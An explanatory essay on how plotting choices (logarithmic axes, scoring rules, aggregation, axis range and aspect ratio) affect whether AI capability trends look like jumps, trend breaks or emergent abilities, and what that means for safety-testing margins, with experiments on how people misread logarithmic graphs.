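# How plotting conventions shape judgments of sudden change in AI capability research

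## What counts as a sudden change in AI capabilities

Researchers track AI progress by testing successive models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and plotting the scores. Developers, regulators and forecasters use these plots to judge whether progress is steady or sudden. A plot's shape depends on the results, but also on its author's choice of axes, scoring rule, averaging method and range of values shown.

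An invented example shows how much those choices matter. A company releases one model a year for five years. The longest programming task each model can finish, measured in minutes of a skilled person's time, is 1, 4, 16, 64 and then 256. Two plots show these results accurately. Plot A has an ordinary vertical axis from 0 to 256. The first three points lie in the bottom sixteenth of the graph, the fourth is a quarter of the way up and the fifth is at the very top. Most people would call that a jump. Plot B has a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the points form an evenly spaced straight line and year five doesn't stand out.

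### Four different claims

A jump is a change of level much larger than the earlier trend would produce over the same interval. AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for jumps, measures their size in years of progress at the previous rate (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its earlier trend all at once has not jumped by this measure.

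The size of a jump depends on how the previous rate is chosen. Between years four and five of the invented series, the task length rose by 192 minutes. It rose by 48 minutes the year before, and at that rate the fifth model brought four years of progress in one, a three-year jump. The average over all the earlier years was only 21 minutes a year, which makes the jump about eight years. If the expected curve is instead a fourfold rise every year, there is no jump. AI Impacts leans toward exponential curves in ambiguous cases, which would favour that last answer. A report of a jump is therefore incomplete unless it names the expected curve.

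A trend break, or kink, is a change in a trend's slope at some point without a jump in its level. An acceleration is a slope that rises over time. The rows below all begin at 10 and end at 90.

| Claim | Six successive scores | Next score if the pattern holds |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10, 20, 30, 70, 80, 90 | 100 |
| Trend break | 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 110 |
| Acceleration | 10, 14, 24, 40, 62, 90 | 124 |

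Distinguishing the terms matters in practice because they lead to different forecasts, shown in the last column. The old pace resumes after a jump but not after a trend break. Nobody can tell from the first high score which has happened, since a single point above the line could also be noise. AI Impacts waits for two fast steps in a row before it treats the faster pace as the new trend.

Whether a trend accelerates depends on the scale of the vertical axis. The invented task lengths accelerate on plot A and rise at a constant rate on plot B. In the last row of the table, the gains grow at every step, but the ratio between successive values rises from 1.4 to 1.7 and then falls to about 1.5, so on a logarithmic axis the growth speeds up once and then slows.

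The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update to those figures, reports that the horizon had been doubling every 7 months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), but closer to every 3.5 months (about tenfold a year) for models from 2024 on. On a logarithmic axis, this is a trend break, after which the slope is twice as steep.

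These claims can also be true at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of the four, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so it showed both a jump and a steeper slope. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on each measure.

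Sources differ on whether a rapid acceleration counts as a sudden change. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research as not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could feel like one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts a drastic enough acceleration as a jump, provided capabilities accelerate relative to the computing power, data and research effort used.

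*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is three-digit arithmetic. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the term in much the same way. Critics attribute the suddenness to the choice of scoring rule.

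A series of scores such as 10, 20, 30, 70 contains a jump but no emergent ability, since even the smallest model could do some of the task. The series 0, 0, 0, 3, 6, 9 meets the bare definition of emergence, but its shape is a trend break. Years of earlier progress can't measure the size of an emergent ability, because the earlier rate was zero and any gain would equal infinitely many years at that rate. AI Impacts therefore treats starts from zero separately, giving the example of the first scooter of a particular brand.

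*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers also use "emergence" for any ability that developers did not explicitly train, such as legal reasoning. An ability can be emergent in this sense and still improve smoothly.

### Three graphs and the choices behind them

Claims about sudden change rest on three kinds of graph, which differ in what the horizontal axis measures.

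A scale plot shows performance against model size, measured in training compute or in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each point is a separate model. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic. Wei defends this in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, arguing that developers scale by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. But few developers train many sizes, and Google DeepMind's paper warns that a smooth process can look discontinuous when five points span many orders of magnitude.

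A training curve plots one model's performance against training steps. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* reproduces a well-known case, in which a network learning modular division improves fairly abruptly from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen problems, long after it has mastered the problems in its training data. Because this change happens within one model's training run, it cannot by itself show that larger models gain abilities suddenly.

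A time trend plots successive models against their release dates. The date is a proxy for the compute, data, research and commercial decisions behind each model. Suppose a benchmark score rises by exactly 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a company increases its compute tenfold every year, then a thousandfold in one year. The time trend jumps by 30 points that year, while the scale plot, which shows score against the logarithm of compute, stays straight. Google DeepMind bases its safety approach on an assumption of "approximate continuity" in the scale-plot sense, but expressly does not assume continuity over calendar time. Its researchers see a significant chance that, if AI automates AI research, capabilities will make a large jump over calendar time while staying on trend relative to research effort.

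Release schedules can also distort a time trend. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases automatically look like faster progress. As a check, it also fitted its curves to daily values interpolated between record-setting models.

On all three graphs, the vertical axis depends on a metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Exact match gives credit only for a fully correct answer, while other metrics give partial credit. Windows on Theory illustrates the difference with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jump height grows smoothly, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

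The range of the vertical axis also affects how large a change looks. A truncated range covers only part of the possible values. A rise from 72% to 78% fills 60% of the graph's height on an axis from 70% to 80%, but 6% on an axis from 0% to 100%.

Aggregation, or combining many results into one point or line, can hide real jumps. If ten tasks each go from 0% to 100% between one model and the next, but each at a different model, their average rises by a steady 10 points per model, although no single task improved gradually. A capabilities index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), aggregates a model's scores on many benchmarks into one estimated number. A smooth trend in such an index is decent evidence about general ability but weak evidence about any particular skill.

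Pretraining loss can be measured without benchmark tasks. It measures how badly a base model, one that has learned only to predict text, predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8 and its loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is 3 in base two. If the probability improves to one in four, perplexity falls to 4 and loss to 2. Loss is therefore already on a logarithmic scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it a good candidate for one such metric.

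### Why suddenness matters for testing and safety margins

A developer that tests for a dangerous capability wants to find it before it arrives, with time left to install safeguards. In the simplest case, the safety margin (the distance below the danger level at which the developer must act) has to cover

*rate of progress × (time between tests + time to install safeguards) + largest plausible jump.*

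Suppose a model's score rises by 2 points a month, the developer tests it every three months, and safeguards take one month to install. Without jumps, a margin of 8 points is enough. If a trend break doubles the rate, the developer needs a margin of 16 points, or can return to 8 by testing monthly. If a jump of 15 points is possible, the original margin must grow to 23, and testing more often does not reduce the added 15 points.

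*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, finds this weakness in one developer's plan to test again when a model shows a material gain in performance. The review argues that by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be larger than the safeguards can handle. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a part on the most advanced models, which is reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance, for instance by time, training compute or stage of development. They also agree to a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment.

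A policy can rest on an assumption of smooth progress even when it appears to set a firm number. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" to provide warning before models developed a dangerous capability. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged in October 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In the same update, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. Both judgments are reasonable if progress is smooth, but would need revisiting otherwise.

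Small models could in principle provide the missing warning, but the record is mixed. Wei notes that models with a thousandth of the compute were enough to predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss was already improving among small models whose scores were still near chance, but this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Google DeepMind's paper cites Owen (2024), whose extrapolations over a tenfold increase in compute missed scores on broad benchmarks by up to 20 percentage points. A developer relying on such a forecast would have to add those 20 points to its margin.

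Google DeepMind regards sudden gains as tolerable if they are moderate in size, rare and confined to narrow skills, since a model that suddenly excels at one skill will usually lack another that a real task requires. Its researchers concede that adequate protection would become economically infeasible if gains were wholly unpredictable.

Some policies use a change in the trend as a trigger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models can cross the threshold for automated research if the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities doubles and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the change. The company compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. "Double" means two years of baseline progress in one. If models normally gain the equivalent of a 9-fold scale-up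 in a year, the doubled rate is about 81-fold. Someone who read "double" on a linear axis would expect 18-fold and raise the alarm far too early.

### What happened, what the plot shows, what the reader concludes

In disputes about sudden progress, people often mix up three questions: what the model did, what the plot shows, and what a reader concludes. In the invented series, the fifth model finished tasks of up to 256 minutes, however the results are plotted. Resolving doubts about that result requires more tasks and repeated tests. What the plot shows depends on the metric, the axes and the aggregation, and anyone with the data can check it by plotting them again. A reader may misjudge even an accurate plot, and checking this requires experiments on people.

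A plot can lead readers to false positives as well as false negatives. Someone who concludes from plot A that the company made a breakthrough in year five has made a false positive error, because the result fits the fourfold yearly trend. Now suppose the fifth model had managed 512 minutes, twice the length the trend predicted and more than four extra hours of skilled work. On plot B, with its axis extended to fit, the new point would sit above the trend line by one ninth of the graph's height, and a reader could easily take it for an ordinary good year. Missing that jump would be a false negative, and a developer who makes this mistake may keep a testing schedule that is already too slow for the model's capabilities.

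## What changing an axis does to the shape of a curve

Anyone who draws a scale plot has to decide how far apart to put 10 billion and 20 billion parameters, and how far apart to put scores of 40% and 50%. These choices change how the line through the same results bends. The chain rule from calculus describes the change exactly, so a reader can work out which features of a plot come from its axes and which would appear on any axes.

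### Logarithmic horizontal axes

Let x be a model's size, y its score and dy/dx the slope, which is the gain in score per added unit of size. A logarithmic axis places each model at u = log x instead of x. On that axis the slope is

*dy/du = x · dy/dx.*

A natural-log axis multiplies each slope by x, so it magnifies changes among large models far more than changes among small ones. If the axis counts in tenfold steps instead, every slope is about 2.3 times as large, but the curve has the same shape. Even a straight line becomes an exponential curve. Carter (2023), in *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs*, drew a straight line through points at every power of ten from 10 to 10¹⁴, and on a logarithmic axis it appeared to rise suddenly.

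A logarithmic axis can also make a curve that is levelling off look like a takeoff. If a model of size x scores y = x/(x + c), where c is the size at which the score is 50%, the score rises from 9% at 0.1c to 91% at 10c. On an ordinary axis the slope is c/(x + c)², which falls as x grows, so each added parameter helps less than the one before. On a logarithmic axis the slope is cx/(x + c)², which equals y(1 − y). This is largest when the score is 50% and close to zero when it is near 0% or 100%, so the curve is S-shaped. A logarithmic plot of models only up to size c would therefore show a flat stretch and then an ever steeper climb, even though returns had been diminishing all along.

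In *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* (Mind Matters, 2023), the economist Gary Smith used a curve with diminishing returns to challenge the plots of Wei and colleagues. The objection matters because they define emergence partly by the curve's shape, with performance near random up to a threshold of scale and well above random after it. On one such curve with diminishing returns, going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters adds 0.1 points to the score, and going from 1,000 billion to 1,001 billion adds only 0.025. But going from 1,000 billion to 2,000 billion adds 17 points. Smith considers both an ordinary and a logarithmic axis sensible, since equal distances represent equal additions on the first and equal multiples on the second.

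Smith also concludes that simple extrapolation from small models would predict the large ones perfectly, but that is true only for someone who already knows the formula. A model of size 0.001c would answer one question in a thousand correctly, so it would most likely score zero on a 200-question test. Even if such small models were measured perfectly, a straight line through their scores would predict nearly 100% at size c, where the true score is 50%.

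Comparing successive gains is a quick way to detect diminishing returns on a plot with a logarithmic size axis. If each model is ten times the size of the last and the score rises linearly with size, each gain is ten times the previous one. Scores of 1%, 3%, 9% and 27% at successive tenfold sizes seem to rise explosively, but the gains only triple (2, 6, then 18 points), so each added parameter contributes less.

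Other curves are S-shaped on both ordinary and logarithmic axes. One is y = x⁴/(x⁴ + c⁴). It belongs to the family y = xᵏ/(xᵏ + cᵏ), which biologists call the Hill equation and use to describe how cells respond to chemical signals. A larger k makes the response more like a switch. Frank (2013), in *Input-output relations in biological systems*, plotted the family for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 on both kinds of axis.

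| Model size | Score when k = 1 | Score when k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.5c | 33% | 6% |
| c | 50% | 50% |
| 2c | 67% | 94% |
| 10c | 91% | 99.99% |

When k is 1, growing from 0 to 0.5c adds 33 points and the next 0.5c adds 17. When k is 4, the same two steps add 6 points and then 44. The k = 4 curve therefore also gets steeper on an ordinary axis, up to a size of about 0.88c and a score of 37.5%, before it levels off. *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve* explains that taking the logarithm of x turns the Hill equation into the logistic function, a standard S-curve with steepness k. An S-curve on a logarithmic axis is therefore not enough to establish that there was a threshold.

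The width of the S is more informative. Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen (2013), in *Ultrasensitive response motifs*, measure it by how much the input must grow to take the output from 10% to 90% of its maximum. The input must grow 81-fold when k is 1, but only threefold (the fourth root of 81) when k is 4. An 81-fold range of sizes could include several models, but a threefold range could easily fall between two neighbouring ones.

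Carter and Wei disagree about the shape of GPT-3's arithmetic curve. Carter replotted the scores on a linear axis and found the relationship fairly linear. Wei had also used a linear axis but still saw a spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Such a plot is hard to judge by eye because, if the axis runs to 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3, the disputed step takes up less than 4% of its width.

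Carter's forecast is a better test. An exponential curve fitted to the six smallest models predicted a score of 5.43% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 7.1%. This is evidence against the claim that nobody could have predicted an improvement. But the forecast was about a quarter too low, it covered only one task, and Carter made it after the result was known. An exponential also implies that each added parameter helps more than the last, which is hard to reconcile with the straight line that Carter fitted to all the sizes.

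One advantage of a logarithmic axis for comparing methods is that if a new technique makes every model perform like one three times its size, the whole curve moves left by a fixed distance and keeps its shape. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) ranks improvements on this basis. A shift to the left means that the same performance takes less compute by a constant factor, whereas a steeper curve means that the compute required grows more slowly as performance rises. The paper's example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip pointless lines of search. Pruning halves the exponent in the compute required and so doubles the slope.

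### Logarithmic vertical axes

If the vertical axis shows v = log y, the slope at each point becomes

*dv/dx = (dy/dx) ÷ y,*

which is the growth rate as a proportion of the current value. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so it becomes a straight line, as the invented task lengths did on plot B. Motulsky (2009), in *The Use and Abuse of Logarithmic Axes*, gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% at every step. It doubles every 7.27 steps, however large it already is.

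Some curves bend in opposite directions on ordinary and logarithmic axes. The series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 has growing gains (3, 5, 7 and 9) but shrinking ratios (4, 2.25, 1.78 and 1.56), so it bends upward on an ordinary axis and flattens on a logarithmic one. Only faster-than-exponential growth bends upward on a logarithmic axis. Saying that METR's time-horizon trend has steepened on a logarithmic axis is therefore a stronger claim than saying it has steepened on an ordinary one.

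Forethought argues that a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis understates progress, while a straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis overstates it. In a plot with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, each further gain requires multiplying the compute again, so a linear axis would soon be too long to fit on a page. Both judgments treat a linear axis as neutral, which is open to dispute when developers scale by multiples.

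Motulsky warns that curve-fitting software fits a trend line to the data, regardless of how the graph is drawn. A straight line fitted to the raw values will therefore look curved on a logarithmic axis. Fitting a line to the logarithms is a different calculation, because it gives a 10% miss the same weight at 1 as at 1,000, whereas a fit to the raw values depends mostly on the largest ones. Two analysts can report different trends from the same results if one fits the raw values and the other fits the logarithms.

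A logarithmic axis also makes progress towards a floor above zero look slower than it is. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, and successive models have error rates of 50%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 12.5%. Each model after the first halves the avoidable errors, but the total error rate falls by 40%, then 33%, 25% and 17%, so the line flattens as though research were stalling. Motulsky notes that exponential decay is a straight line on this axis only if it ends at zero.

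A logarithmic accuracy axis can't show zero, which is a problem for plotting emergent abilities because small models often score exactly zero. Wei suggests plotting the logarithm of the error rate instead, and reports that emergent curves keep their shape. That result was predictable for low scores. Between 0% and 10% accuracy, the logarithm of the error rate falls almost in a straight line as accuracy rises, so replotting barely changes the curve. Replotting has a much larger effect at high scores, where going from 90% to 99% covers as much distance on the axis as going from 0% to 90%.

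A logarithmic axis has no zero, so bars on it have no natural starting point. Motulsky compares bars for values of 200 and 800. The taller bar is about 1.3 times the height of the shorter one if the axis starts at 1, and three times the height if it starts at 100.

A curve can also have a logarithmic scale on an ordinary axis, if the plotted quantity is itself a logarithm. Calling Bullshit's *Proportional Ink and Logarithmic Scales* redrew a plot from a study of how often scholars cite themselves, replacing values on a logarithmic axis with their logarithms on an ordinary one. Only the axis labels changed. Pretraining loss is another example, because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

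### What rescaling preserves

Besides taking logarithms, an analyst could replace y with its square, its square root or any other function g(y) that is smooth and always increasing. All such functions keep higher scores higher, so they preserve every ranking and every reversal of direction. Wei mentions tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. No rescaling of this kind can remove the fall, although one could make the recovery look gradual. A different scoring rule might remove the fall, because it can rank the models differently.

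Crossings also survive a change of vertical scale. Small models do worse when asked to write out their reasoning than when asked to answer directly, while large models do better. The lines for the two ways of prompting therefore cross on any vertical scale, and whether written reasoning helps depends on model size. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) remind experimental psychologists that only crossings guarantee this. If one line rises faster than another without overtaking it, some increasing rescaling will make the two parallel.

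Suppose one company's models improve from 10 to 20 on some measure while another's improve from 100 to 110. The gains look equal on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis the first company's gain looks much larger because its score doubled while the other's rose by 10%. Economists face this problem when they estimate a policy's effect by assuming that two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved that average trends stay parallel under every increasing rescaling only if the whole distribution of outcomes shifts identically in both groups, a condition they call quite restrictive. When they tested this condition on American wages, they rejected it for 2007 to 2015 but not for 2010 to 2015.

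A true gap also survives a change of axis. If a score leaps from 20% to 60% at an exact model size, the right function can make the gap look tiny, but the two values stay separate on every axis. In practice, a true gap is almost impossible to observe in a plot of score against model size, because the space between two points may contain either a leap or a steep climb. Wei accepts that performance might improve smoothly if models existed at every size, but notes that they don't.

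At a trend break, the ratio of the slopes survives. Suppose the slope is a just before the break and b just after it, and the value there is y₀. By the chain rule, the rescaled slopes are

*g′(y₀) · a* and *g′(y₀) · b,*

where g′(y₀) is the slope of the rescaling function at that value. The factor is the same in both and cancels, so the ratio is still b/a. A smooth rescaling of the horizontal axis divides both slopes by a common factor, with the same result. If a trend's slope doubles at a point on a logarithmic axis, it doubles at that point on an ordinary axis too. No smooth rescaling can put a kink in an exponential curve, because its slope just before any point equals its slope just after. A scoring rule with a sharp cut-off isn't smooth, and it can.

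This result applies to slopes at the break itself, which real data only approximate. If a series doubles every year up to 8 and then quadruples to 32 the next year, its slope on a logarithmic axis doubles. On an ordinary axis, the yearly gain rises from 4 to 24, so the slope appears to increase sixfold. The two ratios differ because each gain is an average over a year, and an exponential curve's slope changes during that year. Analysts can avoid this discrepancy by comparing slopes on a scale where both stretches are straight.

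Changing an axis's scale can change a curve's curvature, straightness and apparent size. An analyst can turn any smooth, steadily rising curve into a straight line by picking the function that undoes its bend, and can just as easily make a straight line look explosive. Straightening past results therefore shows little by itself, but it becomes informative if the same scale, chosen before later results are known, also predicts them. Choosing a scale on other grounds would require a natural unit of capability, and whether one exists is disputed.

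### Why swapping date for compute is different

Redrawing a time trend with compute on the horizontal axis is another rescaling if compute grows smoothly with time and never falls. But compute can jump, as in the earlier example of a company that increases it a thousandfold in one year. The order of the points can also change, since a later model may use less compute than an earlier one.

For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, only months after o1 scored 32%. According to Forethought, the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute to answer as the low-compute version of o1. Forethought combined estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold a year and that compute itself becomes about 1.4 times cheaper each year, so the cost of a given result falls roughly fourfold a year. At that rate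 a thousandfold reduction takes five years, so o3's score appears on a plot against time years earlier than would be expected if spending had stayed at o1's level.

o3 may still have been better than o1. Forethought thinks that the two models lie on different curves and that o3 does more for the same money. But OpenAI had tuned o3 for this benchmark, and its published results did not include both models at the same cost, so neither graph shows how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget.

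### Range and aspect ratio

The steepness of a line on the page also depends on how much of each axis the plot shows and on the plot's proportions:

*visible slope = (dy/dx) × (range of x ÷ range of y) × (height ÷ width).*

On a square plot covering five years and scores from 0 to 100, a benchmark score that rises by 10 points a year has a visible slope of 10 × 5/100 = 0.5, an angle of 27 degrees. Cutting the vertical axis to run from 50 to 100 doubles the slope and raises the angle to 45 degrees. Also making the plot twice as tall as it is wide raises the angle to 63 degrees. The same formula works for a logarithmic axis if slopes and ranges are measured in logarithms.

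*Truth or Square* (2020), a study of how people remember charts, notes that extending the horizontal axis to show 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 50 makes a line steeper. This follows from the formula, because the same rise now takes up half the width. *SlopeSeeker* (2024), which describes a search tool for trends, shows the effect of a plot's proportions. One participant had described a 45-degree line as "ascending", but in a wide stock chart the same data appeared at 18.4 degrees, closer to what participants called "growing" or "mounting". The formula gives 18.4 degrees when a plot is three times as wide as it is tall.

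A truncated axis can also make a declining quantity look as if it is about to reach zero. *Choice of y-axis can mislead readers* describes a graph from the German newspaper *Die Welt* that showed diesel's share of new cars. The vertical axis started at 40%, and the trend line continued past the last data point, so diesel cars seemed about to disappear. When the graph was redrawn from 0%, the decline was still clear but looked much less steep.

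Changing a plot's range or proportions multiplies every slope by the same number, so the ratio between the slopes before and after a trend break stays the same, but the visible bend changes. If the visible slope doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the line turns by less than 6 degrees, and the same is true of a doubling from 5 to 10. The bend for a doubling is largest, at about 19 degrees, when the slope goes from about 0.7 to 1.4. A trend break is therefore likely to be harder to see on a very flat or very steep plot.

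This helps explain the long-standing advice to choose proportions that put typical slopes near 45 degrees. Cleveland, McGill and McGill's *The Shape Parameter of Two-Variable Graph* developed a method for choosing the proportions that make slope judgments most accurate. R Documentation's *bank_slopes* describes software that automates the choice by setting the median visible slope to 1. According to *Truth or Square*, later work found that readers comparing very different slopes made fewer errors when the average slope was shallower.

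Range also explains why exponential growth so often seems to have just taken off. Plotting software usually fits the vertical axis to the largest value. On a square plot that starts at zero and covers ten doublings, the visible slope of an exponential curve passes 1 about 2.8 doublings before the right-hand edge, whichever year the plot ends. If the graph is redrawn after each new doubling, the apparent turning point moves forward even though the growth rate hasn't changed.

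### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' measure, years of progress at the previous rate, avoids some of these problems. It is the date when the expected curve would have reached the new value minus the date when that value actually appeared. Because the result is a difference between dates, redrawing the vertical axis doesn't change it, but it depends heavily on the expected curve.

Suppose a measure has yearly values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 32. On the exponential trend, the next two values would have been 16 and 32, so 32 arrived one year early. For a straight line, AI Impacts would use the average rate between the first and last points of the earlier trend, not a line of best fit. That rate is 2⅓ units a year, because the value rose from 1 to 8 in three years. The final gain of 24 units would have taken 10.3 years at that rate but took one, so 32 arrived about nine years early.

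AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts a jump as moderate if it covers at least ten years of progress on the earlier trend, and as large if it covers at least a hundred. Its study of warships shows that the classification can depend heavily on the curve chosen for that trend. With linear or exponential trends, the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven moderate jumps in tonnage and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876. With a hyperbolic trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, they made none. The *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one, which still counts as a moderate jump. An analyst who picks the curve after seeing the data can therefore make many jumps shrink or disappear.

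Dividing a history into periods can instead make jumps appear. Land speed records contain no ten-year jumps when measured against one straight line, but four when AI Impacts treats them as several straight trends.

To deal with some of this uncertainty, the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called those that did "robust". They found 88 jumps of ten years or more in 38 trends, of which only 20 were robust. They had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so even that count is weak evidence about technology in general.

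AI Impacts looked for a jump in progress at AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, using three scales: the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse. None showed a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of scale. But the earlier trend covered only two years of competition, and a smaller jump, such as one of five years, would not have counted.

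The size of a jump in years also depends as much on how slow progress was before as on the size of the gain. In AI Impacts' history of how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic, Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, was a jump of 1,465 years. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, at about 10,000 knots, was a jump of roughly 500 years, because aircraft speeds had already been rising quickly.

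The ten-year threshold is hard to reach in a fast-moving field. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or growth of about 145,000-fold. A model that raised the time horizon from one hour to a full working year of 2,000 hours in a single release would be only about six years ahead of the trend, so it would not count as even a moderate jump.

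## Experiments on how people read logarithmic axes

Whether a logarithmic axis misleads people depends on what they want to learn from the graph. In experiments, readers of logarithmic graphs often misjudge how much a quantity has grown, while readers of ordinary (linear) graphs often underestimate how much an exponentially growing quantity will grow next. Most of the evidence comes from ecology and COVID-19 graphs that newspapers and governments published in 2020.

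### The survey of ecologists

Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America. These readers should be used to logarithmic graphs, since 22% of the papers published in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 had at least one logarithmic axis. Respondents interpreted graphs whose axes were randomly chosen to be either both linear or both logarithmic. The researchers received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. On their overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted the linear graphs correctly, but only 56% interpreted the log–log graphs correctly. On some items the gaps were far wider, at 86% against 9% and 88% against 12%.

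The graphs showed how rabbit and chipmunk populations changed with distance from the edge of a habitat. *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers*, an earlier conference presentation of the survey by Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2017), gives a breakdown by question. Its figures differ from those in the final paper.

| Question | Correct, linear axes | Correct, logarithmic axes |
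|---|---|---|
| Is the population rising or falling? | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| Which population changes more steeply? | 86% | 32% |
| Is the population at the habitat's edge positive, zero or negative? | 92% | 43% |
| Is the change accelerating, constant or decelerating? | 91% | 30% |

An invented example shows what probably went wrong. Suppose that x metres from the edge there are 10√x rabbits and x chipmunks. On log–log axes both populations plot as straight lines, and the chipmunk line is twice as steep. Someone who reads steepness as animals gained per metre would conclude that chipmunks always increase faster. But at 1 metre the rabbits are gaining 5 animals per metre and the chipmunks only one, and the rabbits' rate doesn't fall to the chipmunks' until 25 metres. According to Menge's own account, *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, most respondents who saw a log–log graph made this kind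 of mistake.

Readers who treat the left-hand side of the graph as zero are likely to get the question about the habitat's edge wrong. If a logarithmic distance axis starts at 1 metre, the rabbit line starts at 10, although there are no rabbits at the edge. On the last question, readers may wrongly assume that a straight line means a constant rate of change. The rabbit line is straight, but each extra metre adds fewer rabbits than the one before.

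Menge found no differences by age, gender or career stage, and respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread an axis running from 1 to 100 metres as running from 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰.

The exact percentages call for some caution, because the survey link went to about 8,000 addresses and only about one person in thirteen completed it. The questions also asked about absolute change, so some respondents marked wrong may have correctly judged proportional change instead. In the example, an ecologist who says that chipmunks change more steeply is wrong about animals per metre but right about proportions, because doubling the distance doubles the number of chipmunks and increases the number of rabbits by only 41%.

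### COVID-19 graphs

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents a graph of the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. They then asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. The correct answer was the later period, but the logarithmic curve was flattening by then. In the linear group 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the logarithmic group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. On a similar question about a fictional infection, the figures were about 92% and 10%. Scores this far below chance suggest that people misread the logarithmic graph in a consistent way, probably by taking a flatter line to mean fewer new deaths.

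Both groups overestimated what the total would be a week later. The average prediction was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, while the actual figure was 54,256. In a blog post about the experiment, Romano and colleagues suggest that the higher number at the top of the logarithmic axis may have led people to make higher predictions. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

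A commenter on that post objected that all the questions were about changes over about a week, which are easy to see on a linear graph. The commenter suggested that readers of a logarithmic graph might do better at judging whether new restrictions had slowed transmission, or at forecasting four weeks ahead. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out, but that short-term forecasts probably have more influence on what people do tomorrow.

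Romano and colleagues had much weaker evidence for their conclusion that the choice of axis also changes people's policy preferences. In a simple comparison, the two groups hardly differed in their support for closing nonessential businesses, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks. The linear group wanted businesses to stay closed 2.3 days longer, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

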